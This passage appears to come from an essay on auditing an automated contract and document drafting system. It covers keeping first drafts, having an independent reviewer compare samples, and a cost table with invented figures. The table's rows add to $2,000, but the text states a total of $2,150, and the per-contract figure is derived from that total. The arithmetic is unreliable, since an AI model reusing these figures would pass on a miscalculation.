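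**The builder should save the first draft.** Without it, nobody can count the mistakes that users corrected, as is the case with Draft One. The builder also needs to keep the questions, the answers and the record of gaps. Users have to know that the product keeps this material, and the material may need strict access rules when the documents are medical or legal.

A few weeks after the system writes its first drafts, someone who didn't build it should compare a random sample of the final documents with those drafts. They should check the facts, including those nobody edited, against records or with the people involved. They should also record what happened to each placeholder, such as whether it was completed, deliberately left blank, deleted without an answer, or still there.

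Suppose the follow-up covers 200 contracts and finds the following (the numbers are invented, with costs from the earlier example):

| What happened | Number | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 150 | $2 | $300 |
| Placeholders completed or left | 100 | $1 | $100 |
| Wrong values that somebody corrected | 10 | $5 | $50 |
| Wrong values that survived | 3 | $500 | $1,500 |
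| Placeholders that survived by mistake | 2 | $100 | $200 |

The total is $2,150, or $10.75 per contract. Three surviving errors account for 70% of it, though users would probably complain most about the 150 questions. Halving the questions in response would save $150, but a single extra wrong price would cost more than three times as much.
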